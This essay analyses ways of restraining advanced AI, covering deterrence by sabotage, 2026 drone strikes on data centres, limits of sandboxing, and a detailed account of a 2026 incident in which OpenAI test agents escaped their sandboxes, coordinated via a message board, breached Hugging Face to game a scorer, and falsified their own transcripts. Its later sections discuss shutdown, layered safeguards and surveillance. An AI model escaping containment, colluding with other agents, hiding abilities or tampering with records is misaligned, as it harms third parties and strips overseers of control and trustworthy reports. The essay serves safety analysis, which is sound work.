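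Stuxnet, a quieter attempt, was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It reached computers that were not connected to the internet, probably on portable drives, then changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. According to MIRI, it affected only an estimated 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching. The worm avoided a war, but its secrecy also limited its use as a deterrent, because operators who think their machines are faulty don't know that anyone is threatening them. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that the target doesn't have to know who the saboteur is, but it must at least know that the damage is sabotage.

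Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's "significant quantity". Five months later inspectors still could not confirm how much of this material had survived or where it was. The strikes destroyed equipment but also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme, which would be a problem for a deterrence regime that depends on watching the rival.

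At the end of February 2026, less than nine months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Repeated attacks may suppress a programme for a long time, but the policy is then a continuing war rather than a threat that nobody has to carry out.

These cases are an unfair test of deterrence in one respect, because when a threat works, the project never starts and there is no raid to study. But they also make MAIM look more workable than it is, because none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The brief notes that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but did not. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a country that can destroy the attacker.

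### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a leading cloud provider. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and in some places fire-suppression systems caused water damage.

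Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that its services survive the loss of one. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which disrupted banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September.

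The attack supports one premise of MAIM rather well. A country much weaker than the United States disabled expensive data centres for more than six months, long enough to meet Delaney's standard for successful sabotage. But Amazon had urged customers to move their work to other regions, and a developer with spare capacity elsewhere could do the same with a training run. The attack also disrupted ordinary banks, the kind of harm Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to avoid by putting AI data centres in remote areas.

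We can learn much less about deterrence from the attack, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a dangerous AI project. Its Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts work for the American military there. AWS declined to comment on that claim. Working from the first reports, Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Iran had aimed at the data centres at all (*Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*, 2026). If a government meant such a strike as a limited warning about AI, the target might also struggle to tell what was intended.

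### States, terrorists and AI systems

Deterrence suits states because they have a lot to lose, their leaders usually want to stay in power, and their largest AI projects occupy buildings that a rival can find. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose deterrence to restrain states' intent, and limits on capabilities to stop terrorists.

Even when the target is a state, the threat can influence the people building the system only through their government. In the United States, private companies make many of the key decisions. A frightened American government could order them to stop, but MIRI suggests that it might instead let them hurry because it fears losing its best chance to win. The threat then works only to the extent that the government can control its companies, which depends on law and politics.

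The threat of sabotage is much weaker against a terrorist group. The group might run a downloaded model on a few rented chips, so there would be no large project to sabotage, and both $q$ and $L$ would be small. Some groups would welcome a retaliatory strike because it would bring them attention and recruits. Foreign governments can threaten a state that shelters the group, but this does little if that state is already trying to catch it.

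Anonymous users probably fear prison more than terrorists do, but the threat of prison does little to deter those who expect never to be traced. Sabotaging a data centre because one unknown customer misused it would punish thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

A threat of sabotage could deter an AI system only if the system understood the threat, expected its enemies to carry it out, and cared about the result. If its developers don't know what it wants, nobody can work out what threatened loss would outweigh what it hopes to gain. A system that wanted to keep running would have a reason to hide its abilities until sabotage could no longer stop it. The threat might still prevent loss of control by making governments stop reckless projects early. But once a system has copies outside its developers' control, bombing their data centre punishes the developers and may leave the system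 running.

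## Could physical restraint hold a system that is itself misaligned?

Physical restraint can probably hold a misaligned AI system that has few connections to the outside world and isn't much cleverer than its guards. It is less reliable for a system that people want to use, because every useful connection gives the system a way to affect the world. When the threat is human attackers, a guard can assume that the computer is only a tool, but a misaligned system may itself look for a way past the guard.

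### Isolation and usefulness

The strictest form of what Bostrom called boxing would put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, with no cables to the outside. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) recounts his objection that complete isolation gives up the benefits of the system, but even a minimal channel of communication can't guarantee safety.

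Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined a sealed question-answering system. Such a system might trick, bribe or blackmail its operators into releasing it. It might also give answers that lead people to do what it wants without realising it. Suppose a hospital asks the system to design a cancer drug. Chemists have to make the molecule, and doctors have to give it to patients. Unless they understand the molecule as well as the system does, they are partly trusting what the system tells them.

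The operators could restrict the system's answers. If doctors write down four treatments and the system can only pick one, each answer carries two bits of information, compared with thousands for a page of free text. That leaves little room for persuasion. But doctors who can already list the four best treatments need much less help than doctors who have no treatments to list.

The usual argument about shutdown is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. This is a problem for tripwires, because by the time a system shows a dangerous ability, it may also be able to disable them. The argument applies only to systems that plan ahead and understand that somebody might switch them off.

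### A proof that nobody can check every program

Guards would have an easier job if they could check whether a program is safe before running it. Alfonseca and colleagues argue in a 2021 journal article that no general method for doing this exists. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program.

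The new proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a procedure called Harm that takes any program and its input, and always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ with input $I$. Nothing connects it to the outside world, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then, if $T$ finishes, does something harmful.
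4. This new program harms people if $T$ stops. If $T$ runs forever, the program never reaches the harmful part.
5. Harm's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether $T$ stops.

Because $T$ could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program a general-purpose computer can, and that it can do at least one harmful thing.

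The proof is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title and has little to do with intelligence. A related result, Rice's theorem, implies that if some programs have a particular behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program, including phone apps, whether it has that behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day without any such guarantee, though they doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

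The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know". A developer could run only the programs that the checker proves harmless. This would reject some harmless programs, but no harmful one would get through as long as the checker's description of harm was correct. Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking hardware works on this principle.

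Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such checks work only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty would be far too complex for them. That may be right, but it is a judgement about engineering and not part of the proof.

To show how hard checking can be, they use "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. Among programs for a simple machine with five internal states, the record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians didn't know whether about 40 others would ever stop. An online collaboration settled those cases in 2024, but mathematicians are still far from settling all the programs with six states. The example supports the claim that checking is hard, but it also shows that people can sometimes settle individual cases even when no general method exists.

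Turing's result also requires unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so its program must eventually stop or start repeating itself, and in principle somebody could work out which. In practice there are too many states for this to help, since a single gigabyte of memory has $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Having a guard cut the power after an hour is more useful because it requires no prediction, though it doesn't undo anything the program did during that hour.

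### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI described the events in a technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

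The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and intended most of them to work without internet access or contact with each other. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them get it through an internal service that could reach the internet.

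Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck used the software service to leave notes for one another, and these notes grew into a message board. The stuck agents then used the service to get onto the internet. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

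Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown security flaws and login details that other people had left exposed online. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents four days later.

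The agents seem to have been trying to cheat, not to damage Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already found a way to produce the hidden text. They expected the scorer to check whether they had found it properly as well, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

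This lack of malice did not protect Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

### What the incident shows about isolation

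The incident is strong evidence that a sandbox with one useful opening can fail, even against agents well short of superintelligence. Once one agent had found a way out, it could tell hundreds of others, so separate sandboxes gave much less protection than they seemed to.

The records that guards rely on may also be unreliable. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but a false transcript could mislead people too.

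OpenAI's barriers were mostly software, and the machines behind them were connected to a network, so the incident did not test full physical isolation. A data centre with no outside connection would very probably have prevented this attack. It would also have been less useful, since OpenAI says some of its research work needed web browsing or software packages.

The breach also didn't test all of OpenAI's protections. The company had switched some off to measure what the models could do, and its programs that monitor agents' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

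These are the company's own figures, and it improved the monitors with the benefit of hindsight. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small with so many agents, since a single agent started the main message board. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise tamper with their infrastructure, about 10 still would after the reduction.

The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information, although they say they noted any important removals. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that it made mistakes, so some of the percentages could be far off. Hugging Face discovered the break-in separately, so there is no doubt that it happened.

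In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Christiano argued that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. He thinks it lacked two main escalations, treating humans as obstacles and aiming for complete control. These are large differences. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Ordinary interruptions were enough to stop these agents, but they might not stop agents that had planned for them.

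### Finding every copy

Shutting down an AI system is harder than cutting the power to one computer, because somebody has to find every copy, accept the loss of whatever the system was doing, and decide to act in time. OpenAI had trouble finding the copies and acting in time, even though it owned both the models and the computers they ran on.

OpenAI began containing the agents on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. Finding it took nine days, even though no one has reported that it was hidden. A system that had spread itself deliberately would be much harder to remove. If it had 100 copies and investigators had a 99% chance of finding each one, they would have only about a 37% chance of finding them all, and any copy they missed could make more.

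Shutting down a model also doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had stored in the software service and used it to regain administrator privileges there.

A hidden copy of a model needs hardware to run on. A register of chips, or the proposed off-switches inside them, would make that hardware harder for a copy of a leading model to find, but would do little about small models.

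### Deciding to switch it off

People may also be unwilling to switch off a system they depend on. OpenAI could stop a test without interrupting any customer's work, and it still reported significant costs and delays to its research. If a system were running a country's payments or planning its hospitals' deliveries, officials would have to weigh the possible danger of leaving it on against the certain and immediate harm of switching it off. Christiano's 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* described how this could get worse over time. AI systems would be numerous, think quickly and know their fields deeply, and the world they operated in would become hard for people to understand. Officials would then struggle to judge both the danger from the system and the harm from a shutdown.

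Even without that dependence, people hesitate to stop a system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led investigators to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed a software service, OpenAI took the service offline and found that someone had gained administrator access to it. The people handling the problem didn't grasp the message board's significance. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

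Each alert might have been an ordinary fault at the time, though the right decision looks obvious in hindsight. A rough calculation suggests that staff should stop a run even when they think a fault is more likely than a breach. If stopping costs \$1 million and a breach would cost \$100 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 1%. But the company pays for the stop, while much of the cost of a breach may fall on somebody else, in this case Hugging Face.

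OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It wants shutdown in severe cases to eventually be fully automatic. That would remove human hesitation, and hundreds of agents working together could do a lot in 30 minutes. But an automatic switch is also software, and agents that can take over a cluster of computers might be able to disable it.

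Christiano argues in the lectures that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He expects AI systems to have advantages over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and developing new weapons. Hacking could give a system places to put its copies, and persuasion could delay the decision to remove them. He defines a takeover as the point at which anyone trying to stop the systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. A shutdown therefore has to come before the takeover, when the evidence of danger is likely to be weaker.

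He thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make the chance of a takeover about 50%. He also says that any such number is subjective, because there is no good model and no set of past cases to base it on. One can doubt the number and still accept his practical point that the ability to stop has to exist before anyone needs it. He would probably slow development now, until companies and governments have the security and the institutions to halt it later.

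On 25 July, after the incident, OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model responsible and of models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The pause shows that a developer can halt its own training when it wants to, but OpenAI did so only after its agents had broken into another company, and its competitors were free to continue.

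## Does each approach depend on the other?

Each approach depends on the other, but not to the same degree. Alignment needs physical protection from the day a developer starts training a model. Physical control needs trustworthy people from the start, but it needs trustworthy AI only for work that simple devices can't do and people can't keep up with.

### Guarding an aligned model

A developer that has aligned a model still has to guard the weights, because a thief can train the refusals away. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's conclusion that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. One physical protection is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so copying it would take about six months if the only link out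 carried one megabit a second. That link could still carry text answers to several hundred users at once. But a slow link wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive.

Developers also need to confine a model while they test whether alignment worked. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a capable model could manipulate its overseers or copy its own weights to outside computers before training is complete. Until they finish testing, developers don't know whether the model's aims offer any protection.

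Aligning one developer's model also does nothing to align anyone else's. Peterson and colleagues expect the knowledge of how to build very advanced AI to spread until somebody releases an unconfined system, which would then be limited only by the security of the computers it encountered.

A sufficiently capable aligned system may eventually be able to guard dangerous technologies itself. Until it was ready, people would have to protect the system, and they would need good evidence that it was aligned before giving it the job.

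### Trusting the guards

Physical control depends on people to sign chip licences, hold the keys to vaults and decide how to respond to alarms. People have done similar jobs for nuclear weapons since 1945, but AI produces far more records than people can read. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to leave much of their analysis to one of the two models involved. Carlsmith expects AI systems to help with monitoring and verification, but warns that these systems must be suitably safe.

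Some physical controls, such as a pressure valve or a chip that stops when its licence expires, don't require judgement. Rules that depend on a person's purpose do, as in DNA screening. Physical control therefore needs less help from AI when its rules are crude. An inspector can see that a chip factory is closed, but may need an AI system to search a million log files for a disguised training run. If that system is misaligned, it could hide the run.

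### The arithmetic of layers

Two barriers help most when they fail on different occasions. Suppose a model's refusals stop 90% of attempts and a control on materials also stops 90%. If the failures are independent, the share of attempts that gets past both is $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1%. If the same attempts defeat both barriers, 10% get through and the second barrier adds nothing. For the cases in between, let $r$ be the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share that gets through is

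$$0.01 + 0.09r$$

so with a correlation of 0.5, it is 5.5%.

Failures coincide when they have a common cause, such as a very skilled attacker. Suppose that 8 of every 100 attempts come from experts who can beat any barrier, while everyone else beats each barrier about 2% of the time. Each barrier alone stops about 90% of attempts, but about 8% get past two barriers. A third barrier of the same kind would hardly help, whereas three independent barriers would let through only about 0.1%.

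Putting an AI system in charge of the physical barrier can also make the barrier and alignment fail together. If the AI controlling the barrier and the AI being contained are copies of the same model, a flaw in their training may affect both. A simple device or a model from another developer should fail more independently, though developers who use similar methods and data may well make similar mistakes.

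The number of attempts matters as much as the strength of the barriers. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table gives this probability for independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts.

| Barriers | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6% | 99.996% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 63% |
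| 4 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With two barriers and 1,000 attempts, an average of ten attempts succeed, and at least one success is almost certain. Cutting the attempts from 1,000 to 10 helps about as much as adding two more barriers. This is a good argument for limiting the most dangerous abilities to a few organisations, even ones that are far from perfect.

But real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the barriers share a flaw that anyone can exploit, and that otherwise they hold against everyone. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then only 1%, but if the flaw exists, all thousand succeed. Copies of one AI model are probably closer to this case than a thousand strangers are. Police also arrest some people who fail, which reduces the number of later attempts. The table is therefore a warning about what happens as more people become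 capable of an attack, not a forecast.

Developers have the same problem when they test for misalignment. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes surrounding a model with several independent safeguards, called "bumpers", because no single attempt at alignment is sure to work. It warns that reusing the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them. Suppose a test catches 90% of misaligned models, and the developer retrains a model whenever it fails. If retraining never fixes the underlying problem, a misaligned model has a 65% chance of passing within ten tries. According to the post, half a dozen bumpers would probably be enough to stop any model of the relevant ability from subverting all of them at once, though this isn't guaranteed.

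### Bostrom's vulnerable world

If the number of capable people matters so much, a technology that made everyone capable would be extremely dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some set of inventions will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives.

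Some people would destroy a city even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people, which would be over 8,000 today. Deterrence doesn't work on them, and restricting materials doesn't help when the materials are already in every house.

Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the would-be attackers to change their minds would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is a tenth of the range if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten and a twentieth if it covers six.

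Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective policing could protect the world from such an invention. He illustrates this kind of policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of the world's economic output.

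Even this extreme form of physical control needs trustworthy AI, because people couldn't watch eight billion recordings. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in 10,000 each day, officers would have to deal with 800,000 false alarms. Misaligned software could also protect some wearers by not flagging them.

Surveillance at home wouldn't restrain governments, so Bostrom argues that some dangers also require global governance strong enough to enforce agreements. Under his hypothesis, that power could belong to a single dominant country. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect tyrants from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. He claims only that the hypothesis gives one more reason to build these capacities, and leaves others to weigh it against the reasons not to.

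### What would surveillance cost?

Timing is the most difficult part of Bostrom's argument. Some dangerous discoveries might leave only days to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build, so governments would have to build it before they knew they needed it. They could leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce the risk, he suggests designing the system so that it works only when several independent parties agree and shows officials only the information they need.

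Peterson and colleagues describe an early attempt at something similar. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a monitoring system called Thinthread, which kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the September 2001 attacks, and its later replacement lacked these protections. This is only one case, but it suggests that an agency can abandon privacy protections even when they are technically feasible.

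In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that repression may create the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The idea is plausible, but a novel isn't evidence of how often this happens. And if surveillance stopped 99% of attacks, it would have to increase the number of attackers a hundredfold to cancel that benefit. The objection is stronger against surveillance that is oppressive but not very effective.

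In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) responds to an early version of Bostrom's paper. He doubts that technology is making the scenarios it describes steadily more likely, and he warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Limits on AI don't yet require anything like the Panopticon. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that governments could enforce a cap on computing with the cooperation of a handful of large companies. The chips would report how much they computed without giving anyone access to data or models, and outsiders could inspect the reporting software. He still expects objections about privacy. His argument is sound as long as dangerous AI needs large clusters of specialized chips. Carlsmith thinks governments would need a much more frightening surveillance apparatus to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms.

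### Who holds the switch?

To a foreign buyer, an off-switch in an imported chip looks much like a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system. In July 2025, while Congress was considering a bill to require location verification, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, but it is very hard to prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. The regulator also had a political reason to complain, since China wants its own chip industry.

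The buyer's fear is reasonable even if the seller is honest today, because a later government could use the safety switch to win a trade dispute. Even if several governments had to sign each licence, a country in conflict with most of them could still be refused one, so it would probably look for other chips.

The people who control an AI system may also misuse it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a future in which the US government runs a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. She lists misuse by a model's own developers among the dangers and wants the project to prepare for an attempted power grab by insiders. She also proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model.

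Alignment can make physical control of AI systems more dangerous. Dictators have always needed soldiers and clerks, some of whom refuse orders. AI systems perfectly aligned with their commander would never refuse, so physical control over them would give the commander more power than any army has given a dictator. To prevent this, the systems would have to refuse some orders even from the people in charge, which would make them harder for those people to correct. Nobody has a good way to specify which orders the systems should refuse.

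Carlsmith regards concentrated power as one of the main risks of restraint. He thinks the problem is manageable within a country because a regulator can approve a product without owning it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. A neutral regulator is harder to find between rival countries. If the United States had to show an international body why its next model was safe, it would have to reveal some of its most valuable methods, and it would expect Chinese staff to pass them on. Governments might therefore merge their projects or let one country impose the rules, and both options concentrate power.

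### What the main camps propose

Carlsmith gives restraint a large but limited role. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* describes three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop more powerful AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous a development would be, and capability restraint is the ability to hold back when necessary. A developer's most powerful system has to stay within the "safety range", the set of systems the developer can build safely. Restraint keeps the developer within that range, and safety progress widens it. These categories don't match the division between alignment and physical control, because safety progress includes both shaping an AI system's motives and limiting what it can do.

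Carlsmith also estimates the harm from waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of a civilisation-ending disaster from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years. The calculation assumes that everyone stops together and uses the time well, which he admits is far from how the world works. By the same reasoning, demanding near-certainty of safety before resuming could be a mistake, because later years of research may reduce the risk by very little.

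Others would halt development until somebody has solved alignment. Carlsmith reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that people are currently intelligent enough to solve it. They would use the pause to enhance human intelligence, so that the enhanced people could work on the problem. Carlsmith expects most biological methods to take more than a decade, and warns that enhanced people might seek power too. To show that large efforts are possible, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. This camp needs the most from physical control, which would have to work for many years in every country with advanced chips. But it sees a halt as a way to reach alignment, and doesn't claim that restricting hardware would make a misaligned superintelligence safe.

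In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a milder proposal. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators would improve what Carlsmith calls risk evaluation, but they can't stop a company without the authority to do so. Carlsmith recounts that in 2024 Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies advance quickly, block its adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. The two proposals could be compatible if the coalition used its lead to slow down, but rivals may not believe that it would.

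*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, combines deterrence between major powers with non-proliferation, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and competitiveness, in which a state uses AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces. Deterrence requires each state not to seek dominance, but a worried rival may not be able to tell a state that is seeking dominance from one that is becoming stronger to stay competitive. Carlsmith finds deterrence by sabotage "dangerously unstable", partly because it fails if countries learn to defend their projects. He does see one advantage, which is that it could develop out of existing rivalries without a central authority.

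Supporters of open release worry more about who will lack access. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and only 30 of those offered GPUs, which means much of the world can't train its own advanced models. He argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will use them in places nobody can monitor. His evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey suggests that office workers ignore rules, but it is weak evidence about whether restrictions would stop a terrorist.

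Gomes would distribute weights widely but put safeguards in the chips that run them, under an international body with a role like the IAEA's. His proposal therefore relies heavily on physical control, and old chips can still run the same weights without the safeguards. Peterson and colleagues put more emphasis on defence. They would gradually replace today's insecure software and build networks of automatic monitors that watch one another and reveal information to people only when it meets criteria agreed in advance. This would spread power more widely than Bostrom's Panopticon. But they admit that most techniques for secure software have existed since the 1960s and 1970s and are still not widely used.
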